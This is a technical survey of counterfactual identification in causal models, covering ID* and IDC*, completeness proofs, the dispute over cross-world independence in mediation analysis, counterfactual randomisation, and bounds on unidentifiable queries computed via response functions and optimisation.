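Suppose that x′ is a low dose, x is a high dose, and W is the presence of a side effect, which occurs in 20% of low-dose patients and 70% of high-dose patients. Among low-dose patients with the given value of Z, symptom Y occurs in 20% of those without the side effect and 60% of those with it. The share of these patients with Y is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. If they had taken the high dose, it would have been 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The formula uses the symptom rates of low-dose patients, even though the question is about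 the high dose, because high-dose patients may differ in the unobserved factors that influence both the dose and Y.

Line 4 can also avoid an unnecessary failure. In another of Tikka's examples, education (X) influences work experience (Z), and both influence whether a company hires an applicant (Y). Education and experience share noise. The query is the probability that an applicant with education x′ would be hired if they had education x instead, given that they would then have experience z. ID* fails on the evidence because X and Z_x share noise while X is x′ in one world and x in the other. IDC* moves both conditions out of the evidence, which gives P(y | do(x, z)). ID reduces this to P(y | x, z), the hiring rate among applicants with that education and experience.

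Tikka's software, cfid, was the first implementation of ID* and IDC*. It can also continue to the observational formula when there is one.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Line 8 is the only place where ID* can fail. The simplest failure is in the diagram X → Y without shared noise, in which the effect of X on Y is identifiable. The query P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) is the probability that a person would recover with a treatment and not without it. Pearl calls it the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Its counterfactual graph is

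1 → Y_1 ↔ Y_0 ← 0,

where Y_1 and Y_0 share a bidirected edge because they have the same noise. Researchers call it the w-graph because of its shape. It is a single c-component in which one subscript sets X to 1 and the other sets it to 0, so ID* fails.

Two models like the earlier pair for treatment and recovery show that no other method could succeed. In both, U is a fair coin and X has its own independent noise. Model 1 sets Y = U, and model 2 sets Y = U xor X.

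| U | Y_0, Y_1 in model 1 | Y_0, Y_1 in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

All experiments give the same results in both models, but P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) is 0 in model 1 and 1/2 in model 2. The treatment affects nobody in model 1, while in model 2 it cures half the people and harms the other half.

Each experiment gives data from only one world, so experiments can show how often Y_1 equals 1 and how often Y_0 equals 1, but not how often both equal 1 in the same person. When variables from different worlds share no noise, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, so it can be computed from experiments.

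### How the proof of completeness works

Proving that ID* is complete requires such a pair of models for every conflict that stops it at line 8. Shpitser and Pearl start with the w-graph and one other family of graphs, then use two lemmas to cover all other cases.

The second family consists of zig-zag graphs, in which X influences two different variables, Y and Z, that are connected by a path of bidirected edges, possibly through other variables. The query involves Y under do(x), Z under do(x′), and the variables in between. The shortest version has the edges X → Y, X → Z and Y ↔ Z, with a fair coin U entering the functions for both Y and Z. In model 1, Y and Z both equal U xor X. In model 2, both equal U. In any single experiment, X has the same value for Y and for Z, so in both models Y always equals Z and each value occurs half the time. But Y_0 and Z_1, the values of Y under do(X = 0)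 and Z under do(X = 1), always differ in model 1 and always agree in model 2.

When the path contains further variables, each variable in model 1 is the parity of its inputs. Model 2 is the same except that Y and Z ignore X. Within one world, X enters the total parity of the other variables twice, through Y and Z, and cancels. When Y belongs to the world with X = 0 and Z to the world with X = 1, the two values of X don't cancel, so the total parity differs between the models. Small random flips make every experimental outcome possible, as in the parity models for hedges.

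The two lemmas extend these pairs of models to larger graphs:

- The downward extension lemma adds a new variable W as a child of variables in the query. If the query about its parents is unidentifiable, so is the same query about W. One can choose the function of W so that its distribution preserves the difference between the two models.
- The contraction lemma merges two variables into one, whose values are pairs of the old values. If a query was unidentifiable before, it remains so, because the merged diagram contains less information about the same models. The merge must not create a directed cycle, and there are further conditions that keep the interventions in the query consistent.

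Whenever ID* fails, these steps can build the relevant part of the counterfactual graph from a w-graph or a zig-zag graph. This also gives a graphical criterion. A query without evidence is unidentifiable if and only if the counterfactual graph has a c-component S and a parent X of S for which one of the following holds:

- Interventions set X to different values for different members of S.
- An intervention sets X to x, while S contains a copy of X with the observed value x′.

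In the diagram X → Y with X ↔ Y, ID* fails on the query P(y_x, x′) because of the second kind of conflict. If X has only two values, however, the subtraction used for the untreated patients gives P(y | do(x)) − P(y, x). Both results hold because completeness concerns all models with the diagram, including those in which X has more values. For this kind of conflict, the completeness proof uses the contraction lemma, which gives the merged variable at least four values. A researcher who knows that the treatment is binary can therefore try the subtraction when ID* fails.

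For IDC*, the remaining step is to show that if line 5 fails, the conditional probability is unidentifiable too. Shpitser and Pearl refer to the proof for IDC, which is much the same, instead of writing out every step.

### Nested counterfactuals and limited experiments

Some queries nest one counterfactual inside another. Suppose that exercise (X) influences cholesterol (M), and both influence heart disease (Y). To measure how much exercise prevents heart disease other than by changing cholesterol, we can imagine that people exercise but keep the cholesterol level they would have had without exercise. If x means no exercise and x′ means exercise, this outcome is Y_{x′, M_x}. The natural direct effect is the average of Y_{x′, M_x} minus the average of Y_x.

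Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that one can always rewrite a nested counterfactual without nesting:

P(Y_{x′, M_x} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{x′, m} = y, M_x = m).

Each value u of the noise determines exactly one value m of M_x. For that u, setting M to M_x is the same as setting it to m. Grouping the values of u by m gives the formula.

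Suppose that exercise and cholesterol share an unobserved cause, but neither shares one with heart disease. Y_{x′, m} and M_x then have no common noise, so their joint probability is a product:

P(Y_{x′, M_x} = y) = Σ_m P(y | x′, m) P(m | do(x)).

Observational data supply the first factor, but the second requires an experiment on exercise. Suppose that such an experiment finds high cholesterol in 50% of people who do not exercise and 30% of those who do, and that the disease rates are as follows:

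| | Normal cholesterol | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 10% | 30% |
| Exercise | 5% | 20% |

Without exercise, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20% would get heart disease. With exercise but unchanged cholesterol, 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5% would. With exercise and the change in cholesterol it causes, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5% would. Exercise therefore lowers the rate by 10.5 percentage points in total, and 7.5 of these do not depend on the change in cholesterol.

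If cholesterol and heart disease shared noise, no set of experiments would determine this direct effect. Y_{x′, m} and M_x would belong to one c-component with conflicting values of X. We can check this with a fair coin U that enters the functions for M and Y:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | U xor X | U |
| Y | U xor X xor M | U xor M |

Unless an experimenter sets M or Y, Y is always 0 in both models. If an experimenter sets M, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both models, whatever the value of X. So no experiment can distinguish the models. But Y_{x′, M_x} is always 1 in model 1 and always 0 in model 2.

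Correa and colleagues also drop the assumption that every experiment is available. Their algorithm, CTFID, takes the same input as general identifiability, a diagram and a list of experiments. It has four steps:

1. Remove irrelevant interventions from the subscripts. Return 0 if an event is impossible, and delete repeated events.
2. Add the ancestors of the query variables in each world. Rewrite every variable so that its subscript sets exactly its parents, with values taken from the query or from the sum over ancestors.
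3. Split the resulting joint probability into factors, one for each c-component.
4. Fail if any factor contains a conflict. Otherwise each factor equals an ordinary intervention effect, which the algorithm tries to compute from one of the available experiments. If it can compute all of them, it multiplies them and sums over the added ancestors.

A conflict in step 4 has the same form as in line 8 of ID*, but CTFID finds it without constructing a counterfactual graph. Correa and colleagues show that replacing the last line of ID* with a call to the algorithm for general identifiability makes it succeed on the same queries as CTFID. If the list contains only observational data, CTFID and the adapted ID* both decide whether those data determine a counterfactual.

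A second algorithm handles queries with evidence. It groups the ancestors of the outcome and evidence variables, merging groups that overlap or share noise, and keeps only the groups that contain an outcome variable. The other groups contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability, so that factor cancels even if it is unidentifiable. In the hiring example, the factor for education and experience cancels.

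### The objection to the proof for conditional queries

Correa and colleagues state that both of their algorithms are complete. In 2023, Kivva and colleagues objected to the proof for queries with evidence. The proof uses models that violate positivity, and one of its equations is wrong.

The proof must show that if the joint probability of outcome and evidence is unidentifiable, the conditional probability is too. It starts with two models that give different joint probabilities and adds hidden switches to one evidence variable and one outcome variable. When a switch is on, its variable takes a chosen value regardless of its usual function. The last step is to calculate the probability of the chosen values in the modified models.

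Kivva and colleagues consider a case with two evidence variables, X0 and X1, where only X0 and the outcome Y have switches. There are four cases to add up, and the published equation is wrong in two of them:

| Switches that are on | Published probability of the chosen values | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | P(x0, x1, y) | P(x0, x1, y) |
| Y only | P(x0, x1) | P(x0, x1) |
| X0 only | P(y) | P(x1, y) |
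| Both | 1 | P(x1) |

The published equation omits the requirement that X1 take its chosen value, although no switch controls X1. It is correct when there is a single evidence variable and a single outcome, but not in general. The rest of the argument depends on this equation, so Kivva and colleagues conclude that the proof fails unless someone repairs this step.

The algorithm may still be complete despite the faulty proof, and Kivva and colleagues do not give an identifiable query on which it fails. Their own proof, which respects positivity, covers conditional effects in which the outcome and the evidence belong to the same world. It does not cover evidence from a different world, such as the dose that a patient actually took. For queries with such evidence, this step still needs a valid proof to establish completeness for an arbitrary list of experiments.

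The objection does not apply to queries without evidence, because the proof does not use this equation for them. It also does not apply to IDC*, which assumes that all experiments are available and has its own proof. Researchers still treat ID* and IDC* as complete, for example in Tikka's work and, more recently, in *Computational Identifiability* (2026).

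## Independence assumptions on the noise, within one world and across worlds

ID and ID* start from a causal diagram, which rests on the assumptions that each exogenous variable enters at most two functions and that functions with no bidirected edge between them have independent noise. The two-function limit restricts the data but does not affect which effects are identifiable. The independence assumption has a weaker version, which is enough for ID, and a stronger version, which ID* needs and researchers have long disputed.

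### Noise that enters more than two functions

An unobserved cause often influences many observed variables. General health, for example, may affect how much people exercise, what they weigh and how well they sleep. To turn a graph with such hidden variables into a causal diagram, one computes its latent projection. Shpitser defines this as a graph over the observed variables only, with two kinds of edge:

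- An arrow from V to W, if the original graph has a directed path from V to W with only hidden variables in between.
- A bidirected edge between V and W, if a path with arrowheads at both ends connects them, contains no collider and has only hidden variables in between.

General health, a hidden cause of exercise, weight and sleep, is represented by three bidirected edges, one between each pair. Three separate hidden causes, each influencing one pair, would give the same edges. By Richardson and colleagues' result, the same effects are identifiable in both cases.

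ID's formulas stay correct when a noise variable affects more than two observed variables, because the split into c-components requires only that no noise variable enter functions in two different components. If a hidden variable influences three observed ones, bidirected edges connect all three, so they are in the same component. ID also stays complete, because one hidden variable can consist of several independent coins, each of which affects only two functions. The parity models used to prove non-identifiability are therefore special cases of models with these wider noise variables.

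The two kinds of graph can still allow different data. Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, considers three binary variables that are always equal and take each value with probability 1/2. One hidden coin that all three copy produces this distribution, but three independent hidden variables, each influencing one pair, cannot. Evans credits this impossibility result to a 2012 paper by Fritz.

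Suppose X1, X2 and X3 always agree, where X1 and X2 share the noise A, X2 and X3 share B, X1 and X3 share C, and all noise terms are independent. Given A, X1 and X2 are independent because their remaining noise is independent. Two independent variables that always agree must be constant, so A alone determines X1. The same argument for X1 and X3 shows that C alone determines X1. But A and C are independent, so X1 is independent of itself. It must therefore be constant and cannot take two values with probability 1/2 each.

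The restriction holds even under positivity, when every combination of values has nonzero probability. A more general result by Evans implies that, if only pairs of variables share noise and each of the three variables is 1 half the time, at least one pair must disagree at least 1/12 of the time. All three therefore cannot agree in 95% of cases.

Pearl and Thomas Verma claimed in 1992 that one can assume without loss of generality that each hidden variable has exactly two children. Evans points out that this is correct for conditional independence but not for everything else a graph implies about the data, and therefore uses edges that can join any number of variables. Graphs with the same projection in this notation allow the same distributions, with or without interventions.

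With discrete variables, the difference is limited to inequalities. *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2015) shows that all the equations a hidden-variable graph imposes on the data follow from its ordinary projection, including the constraint from the earlier example that X1 and X4 become independent after one fixes X3. The limit of 1/12 on disagreement is an inequality, so a researcher who reads each bidirected edge as a separate cause could reject a correct diagram because three variables agree too often.

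Shpitser and Pearl say in a footnote that their results extend to other noise distributions if bidirected edges can represent them so that d-separated sets of noise variables are independent. They leave the exact conditions open. Checking the noise variables in pairs is not enough. Suppose U1 and U2 are independent fair coins and U3 is their parity, and let X = U1, Y = U2 and Z = U3. Any two of the noise variables are independent, so a researcher who checks only pairs would draw no edges. The diagram would then imply that X, Y and Z are mutually independent, although any two of them determine the third. The diagram X ↔ Z ↔ Y satisfies the condition in the footnote. Drawing a bidirected edge between every pair of variables is always safe, but few effects are then identifiable.

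### What ID needs: independence within one world

The debate about independence centres on the diagram with arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y and no bidirected edges. A is a treatment, Y an outcome, and M a mediator, a variable through which the treatment may affect the outcome. Suppose all three are binary. The noise in M matters only because it determines what M would be under each treatment, so we can represent it by the pair (M_0, M_1). Similarly, we can represent the noise in Y by the four values Y_{0,0}, Y_{0,1}, Y_{1,0} and Y_{1,1}, where Y_{a,m} is the value of Y under do(a, m).

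Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, compare two readings of the missing bidirected edges:

- Independent errors, Pearl's reading: A, the pair (M_0, M_1) and the group of four Y values are independent of one another.
- The single-world model, which James Robins introduced in 1986 under the name FFRCISTG: for each choice of a and m, the three variables A, M_a and Y_{a,m} are independent.

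Independent errors imply the single-world model, but the converse is false. For example, the single-world model allows M_0 and Y_{1,m} to be dependent. Independence between variables from incompatible interventions, such as these two, is called cross-world independence.

The seven binary variables above have 2^7 = 128 combinations of values, so 127 numbers specify their joint distribution. The single-world model imposes 14 equations and leaves 113 numbers free, while independent errors leave 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 free. Shpitser and colleagues report this difference of 94 and state that it grows to 32,423 with four binary variables.

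ID needs only the single-world model. When A = a and M = m, the observed M equals M_a and the observed Y equals Y_{a,m}, so

P(a, m, y) = P(A = a, M_a = m, Y_{a,m} = y) = P(a) × P(M_a = m) × P(Y_{a,m} = y).

All the subscripts come from the same combination of values, and the same holds for the factorisation into c-components in larger diagrams. Shpitser and colleagues derive a version of ID from single-world assumptions alone. ID remains complete under these weaker assumptions, because the parity models have independent errors and therefore satisfy them.

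Thomas Richardson and Robins introduced a graph, the single-world intervention graph or SWIG, that shows these independences. Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs*, describe how to construct it:

1. Split each variable under intervention into a random half and a fixed half. The random half keeps the incoming edges, and the fixed half keeps the outgoing arrows.
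2. Add the fixed values to the names of the variables they influence.

The SWIG for do(a, m) in the mediation diagram has the arrows a → M_a, m → Y_{a,m} and a → Y_{a,m}, and A has no edges. The fixed halves block every path through them, so A, M_a and Y_{a,m} are independent by d-separation. M_0 and Y_{1,m} never appear in the same SWIG.

The random half of A is the treatment a person would have taken without the experiment. The model therefore covers some counterfactuals, such as the outcome under treatment among people who would have refused it. Testing its assumptions requires observing a person's natural choice just before overriding it.

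### The same experiments with different answers

Cross-world independence matters for nested counterfactuals such as Y_{1,M_0}, the outcome with treatment but with the mediator at its untreated value. As in the exercise example, the formula multiplies two probabilities from different worlds:

P(Y_{1,M_0} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{1,m} = y) P(M_0 = m)

= Σ_m P(y | A=1, m) P(m | A=0).

The second line needs only single-world independence, but the first uses the cross-world independence of Y_{1,m} and M_0.

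For an example without cross-world independence, let U, V and W be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let another coin determine A. Set M_0 = U and M_1 = V. Let Y_{1,m} be 1 if m = U and 0 otherwise, and let Y_{0,m} = W. The table shows the outcomes under treatment, where Y_1 is the outcome if M takes its value under treatment.

| U, V | M_0 | M_1 | Y_{1,0} | Y_{1,1} | Y_1 | Y_{1,M_0} |
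|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an experimenter sets A to either value, M and Y behave like two independent fair coins. If the experimenter also sets M, Y is still a fair coin and is independent of the value M would have had. A model in which M and Y are unrelated coins gives the same results in every experiment. In that model, P(Y_{1,M_0} = 1) is 1/2, as the formula predicts, but in this one it is 1. The probability would be 0 if Y_{1,m} were instead 1 when m differs from U.

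*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. Some villagers take part in a randomised trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness (A = 1). The others (A = 0) can buy the drug in local shops. M is whether a person takes the drug, and Y is whether their vision is poor nine months later. The drug sometimes causes an immune reaction that damages the eye, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that treats this reaction.

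Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination influences who takes the drug, but it has no effect on vision beyond the drug's because there is no clinic. In the trial, chance decides who gets the drug, but the inclination influences who accepts treatment at the clinic, and therefore their vision. The inclination plays the role of U in the coin example. Y_{1,M_0} is the vision a person would have if they decided about the drug as they would outside the trial but had access to the clinic. The single-world model holds for A, M and Y, but M_0 and Y_{1,m} are dependent, so the formula can give the wrong answer.

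Neither version of the diagram works for both ID and ID*. With the edge M ↔ Y, which Pearl's convention requires because the two functions share noise, ID fails on P(y | do(a, m)), although P(y | a, m) is the correct answer. Without the edge, ID is correct, but ID* returns a formula that can be wrong. Robins and colleagues avoid ID's failure by drawing a separate SWIG for each value of A, in which the inclination influences only one of M and Y.

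### The dispute over cross-world independence

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a field roughly divided into "skeptics" and "advocates" of Pearl's model. In that model, cross-world independence needs no separate justification, because a researcher who leaves out the bidirected edge between M and Y has already judged that they share no source of noise.

Advocates can also point to questions that seem to require cross-world quantities. Pearl cites a US court that said the central question in employment discrimination cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. If A is race and M is qualifications, the question is what would happen if A changed while M kept its value.

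Robins and Richardson object that no experiment on the variables in the diagram could confirm the additional cross-world assumptions, whereas experiments could in principle test every independence in the single-world model. They also defend the principle "no causation without manipulation", under which a causal quantity should correspond to something a person could do.

An alternative is to split the treatment into components. Suppose that smoking raises blood pressure only through nicotine, and that its other effects on the heart come only from the rest of the smoke. The direct effect is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial could measure. The formula is the same as before, but it now describes a single intervention, so a trial could show it to be wrong. If someone could split A this way in the coin example, the trial would find Y = 1 every time, not half the time.

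Splitting the treatment into components has drawbacks. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that the resulting effects are those of modified treatments, so the investigator has to explain concretely what the components are. This is easier for cigarettes than for race. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that an unobserved common cause of M and Y still prevents identification when everyone in the available data received both components or neither.

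In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim defend Pearl's way of drawing diagrams. They show that, for two variables X and Y, models in which the noise is dependent but Y_x is still independent of X have measure zero among all models, because the independence requires the numbers to match exactly. They regard such independence as unstable and keep the bidirected edge. This is reasonable for accidental cancellations, but less convincing for the river blindness case, where the independence comes from the randomisation and the lack of a clinic, and would survive changes to all the other numbers.

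Pearl's assumption does not specify how the values of a single variable in different worlds, such as Y_0 and Y_1, are related. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this relationship an arbitrary and unfalsifiable choice. It separates the choice from the rest of the model, so an analyst can change it without changing the model's predictions for ordinary experiments.

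### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Whether an assumption about two worlds is testable depends on what an experimenter can do. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies this under the assumption that each unit, such as a person, can go through each causal mechanism only once. An ordinary experiment replaces a person's treatment X, which changes what every later mechanism receives. The paper adds a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, which changes the value of X that one mechanism receives without erasing X's natural value or changing the value of X that other mechanisms receive.

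One example is a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic videos, where the question is whether a car's colour (X) affects the ticket decision (Y) directly, and not only by changing how the car is driven (Z). Unobserved factors may influence both Z and Y, so even experiments that randomly assign cars to drivers do not determine the direct effect. But auditors can film a blue car, recolour it red in the video, and run the system on the edited video. The system's decision is then a sample of Y_{red, Z_blue}, provided that the system detects the colour only from the pixels that the auditors changed.

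Raghavan and Bareinboim give a complete algorithm for deciding which distributions an experimenter can sample in this way, given the diagram and the available procedures. If the experimenter can separately set the input to every mechanism, the rule is simple. List the variables in the query and their ancestors in the corresponding worlds. The distribution can be sampled if and only if no variable appears on this list under two different interventions. For the diagram X → Y:

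| Distribution | Can an experimenter sample it? |
|---|---|
| Y_x together with the natural X | Yes, by observing the choice and then overriding it |
| Y_x together with the natural X and Y | No, because Y appears twice |
| Y_x together with Y_x′ | No, for the same reason |

In the mediation diagram, M_0 and Y_{1,m} pass this test, so an experimenter who can give the mechanisms for M and Y different values of A can check whether M_0 and Y_{1,m} are independent. In the coin example, the experimenter would find that they are not. Giving the two mechanisms different values of A in effect splits the treatment into components, as Robins and Richardson proposed.

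Yang and Bareinboim use this result to refine the debate about which assumptions are testable. They define models intermediate between single-world models and Pearl's, in which a missing edge implies only the independences that counterfactual randomisation could test. The formula for Y_{1,M_0} is valid in one of these models. Pearl's model also implies that the natural A is independent of M_0 and M_1 jointly, which the formula does not need and no known experiment can test. A researcher can therefore accept the formula without accepting everything in Pearl's model, but the formula's key assumption remains untested unless someone runs the more demanding experiment.

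The additional data can matter in practice. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a college that uses one program to decide on admission and another to decide on scholarships, with both programs inferring race from the applicant's name. They trained 1,000 pairs of programs to satisfy fairness measures from ordinary experiments, and nearly half of the pairs still had a disparity above 5% on the counterfactual measure. Showing the two programs different names for the same applicant allows training on the counterfactual measure itself, and nearly all the programs trained this way met the requirement. This would not work if both programs relied on a single summary of the application, because the summary would have to reflect two names at once.

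ID* uses only data from ordinary experiments, so some queries on which it fails, such as the direct effect of exercise when cholesterol and heart disease share noise, can be answered if counterfactual randomisation is possible. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm for identification from the data such randomisation produces and proves it complete. It also establishes which counterfactuals remain unidentifiable even with all the data an experimenter could physically collect.

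## How many values the noise needs, and bounds when a query is not identified

ID and ID* allow any noise distribution, so an exogenous variable can be a coin toss, a real number, or everything unrecorded about a person's genes and upbringing. If the observed variables have finitely many values, every model has a counterpart with the same diagram, finitely many noise values, and the same answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual query. In principle, a computer can therefore find the smallest and largest values an unidentifiable query could have by searching only the models with finitely many noise values that fit the data.

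### Response functions

A noise value affects an observed variable only by determining how that variable responds to its parents. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, give an example with binary variables Z → X. The noise U is uniform between 0 and 3, and X is 1 if U lies between Z and Z + 2, and 0 otherwise. U has infinitely many values, but they produce only three ways for X to respond to Z. If U is below 1, X is the opposite of Z. If U is between 1 and 2, X is 1 whatever Z is. If U is above 2, X equals Z. Replacing U with a variable that takes three values with equal probability would therefore leave all interventional and counterfactual probabilities unchanged.

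Each noise value selects a function from parent values to child values, called a response function. Balke and Pearl introduced this idea in 1994. A binary variable with one binary parent has four possible response functions: always 0, always 1, copy the parent, and reverse the parent.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers every diagram with finite observed variables. If C is the c-component of the variables that U affects, U needs at most this many values:

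the product, over all V in C, of the number of functions from the values of V's observed parents to the values of V.

If X and Y are binary, with X → Y and X ↔ Y, the shared noise needs at most eight values. X has no observed parents, so its response function is a constant, either 0 or 1. Y has four response functions. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a value of X and a response function for Y, and each noise value can represent one pair. Given any model of this graph, we can build a new one by assigning to each pair the probability that X, Y_0 and Y_1 have the corresponding values in the original model. Those three variables determine X and Y under every intervention, so the two models agree on every query.

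The proof is harder when several independent noise variables affect the same c-component. In the diagram Z → X → Y with Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y, one noise variable enters the functions for Z and Y, and another enters those for X and Y. The formula gives each of them 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values. Merging them into a single variable would let Z and X share noise, which the diagram forbids. Zhang and colleagues instead simplify one noise variable at a time:

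1. Hold the first noise variable at one of its values. The other noise then gives a probability to each of the 32 combinations of response functions, which makes a list of 32 numbers.
2. The probabilities in the whole model are the average of these lists over the first noise variable.
3. By a theorem of Carathéodory in geometry, a weighted average of at most 32 of the lists gives the same result. Keep the noise values that belong to those lists, with the new weights, and discard the rest.
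4. Do the same for the second noise variable.

The functions stay the same, so the diagram does not change. The joint distribution of the response functions also stays the same, and every counterfactual probability depends only on that distribution.

Restricting the noise to finitely many values therefore makes no additional query identifiable, because if two models agree on the data and disagree on the query, so do their finite counterparts. The number of noise values can still be enormous. A binary variable has 16 response functions if it has two binary parents, 65,536 if it has four, and more than four billion if it has five. The theorem does not apply if an observed variable is continuous.

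### Bounds from response types

ID* fails on P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0), the probability that a person would recover with a treatment and not without it, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Experiments still restrict the answer. Suppose that in a large trial 70% of people recover with the treatment and 30% without it. The four response functions for Y divide the population into four types, and the only unknowns are their shares. Let h be the share whom the treatment harms, meaning those who recover only without it. The 30% who recover without treatment consist of this group and those who recover either way, so the latter make up 0.3 − h. Similar subtraction gives 0.4 + h for the people whom the treatment helps and 0.3 − h for those who never recover. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.3, and P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0), which equals 0.4 + h, lies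 between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Type | Y_0 | Y_1 | Share if h = 0 | Share if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The treatment therefore helps between 40% and 70% of people. The trial alone cannot narrow these bounds, because each of the last two columns describes a model that reproduces its results. If the treatment is known to harm nobody, then h is 0 and the answer is exactly 40%. This assumption is a form of monotonicity (the next section covers a related condition on continuous noise). The trial could have refuted it by showing fewer recoveries with the treatment than without, but it cannot confirm it.

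More data can tighten the bounds. Suppose we also have records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, with unobserved factors influencing both choice and recovery. Half took it, and 90% of them recovered, compared with 10% of the others. Every harmed patient in these records either took the treatment and did not recover, or went without it and recovered. Each of these groups makes up 5% of all patients, so h is at most 0.1, and the treatment helps between 40% and 50% of patients. The records alone would give bounds of 0 and 90%.

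### When the optimisation is linear, and what it costs

The same calculation works for any query. The unknowns are the probabilities of the finitely many noise values, and the data impose equations on them. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values of the query that satisfy those equations. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, notes that for discrete variables most queries, data and assumptions can be written as polynomials in these probabilities.

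The problem is linear when no two unknown probabilities multiply each other, as in the example above and in the instrumental-variable diagram that Balke and Pearl studied, Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y. In that diagram, Z has its own noise, but the data give the distribution of Z directly. That leaves 16 unknowns, one for each pair of response functions for X and Y. Standard software solves linear problems of this size quickly.

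When independent noise variables affect the same c-component, their probabilities multiply and the problem becomes a polynomial program. For Z → X → Y with Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y, there are 64 unknown probabilities. The program must also choose the functions, because the theorem limits the number of noise values without specifying what each one does. This adds 2,144 binary unknowns. Zhang and colleagues note that solving such a program can take exponential time. According to Rossetto and Antonucci's *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026), Zaffalon and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing these bounds is NP-hard.

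Rossetto and Antonucci avoid the polynomials by not using the diagram. They assume only an order of the variables that the query implies, and let a single noise variable enter every function, which makes the problem linear. They then reduce the size of the problem by grouping the noise values that give the same observed outcome and the same answer to the query. One of their examples uses the Berkeley admissions data, with gender, six departments and the admission decision. Each noise value specifies a gender, a department for each gender, and a decision for each of the 12 combinations, so there are 2 × 6² × 2¹² = 294,912 noise values. Grouping reduces these to 60.

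The price is wide bounds. The query is the direct effect of gender on admission, with each applicant's department kept at what it would have been for the other gender. The bounds run from −0.691 to 0.688, whereas a standard diagram from the fairness literature gives a single value, 0.043. Nearly all the precision in that number comes from the diagram. In a second example, from a heart disease trial, Rossetto and Antonucci add assumptions one by one. The query is the effect of the treatment when an experimenter holds a mediator at a fixed value:

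| Assumptions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the order of the variables | −0.599 | 0.694 |
| The treatment shares no noise with the other variables | −0.200 | 0.385 |
| The same, and no variable ever lowers another | 0.000 | 0.035 |

Zhang and colleagues keep the diagram and approximate the bounds by sampling. Their method starts from a prior distribution over finite models, then alternates between sampling each person's noise value given the current model and sampling a new model given those noise values. Each model gives a value of the query, and with enough data the range of these values approaches the true bounds. How often a value comes up within that range still depends on the prior, so the data do not support using the most frequent value as an estimate.

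In simulations on the front-door graph, where the effect is identifiable, the sampled values approached the correct value, 0.5085. For P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) with shared noise and 1,000 observations, the range matched the known bounds of 0 and 0.6775. Zhang and colleagues also filtered data from a stroke trial to imitate unobserved confounding. For the average outcome with aspirin alone, on a scale from 0 to 3, their bounds were 0.44 and 2.32, an older method's were 0.31 and 2.87, and the true value was 1.34.

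The sampler has to run again for every new data set. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, avoid this by training a single neural network in advance. They draw random diagrams and finite models, generate data from each, and train the network to predict the query's value from the data. Because the random draws can come arbitrarily close to any model with finite observed variables, the range of the network's predictions should approach the true bounds as the data set grows, provided the network is large enough and the training succeeds.

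Bellot and Dhir tested the network on two binary variables, averaging over 100 runs:

| Observations | Average width, network | Average width, sampler | Time, network | Time, sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 4 ms | 1,053 ms |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9 ms | 1,147 ms |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 25 ms | 1,521 ms |

The network's intervals contained the right answer in at least 99% of cases. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because the sampler needs a diagram, so Bellot and Dhir ran it on every possible diagram and combined the results. The times also exclude training. The test does not show whether the approach works for larger problems, where the number of noise values grows as fast as the number of response functions.

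### Testing identifiability by optimisation

If the minimum and maximum are equal, the data determine the query, and checking this does not require a formula. In the three-survey example from Kivva and colleagues, do-calculus cannot derive the number of people who both cough and sleep badly, but the minimum and maximum would both be 1,050.

The test also uses the number of values each variable can take. If X is binary and experimental data are available, the minimum and maximum of P(y_x, x′) are equal even when X and Y share noise, a case in which ID* fails.

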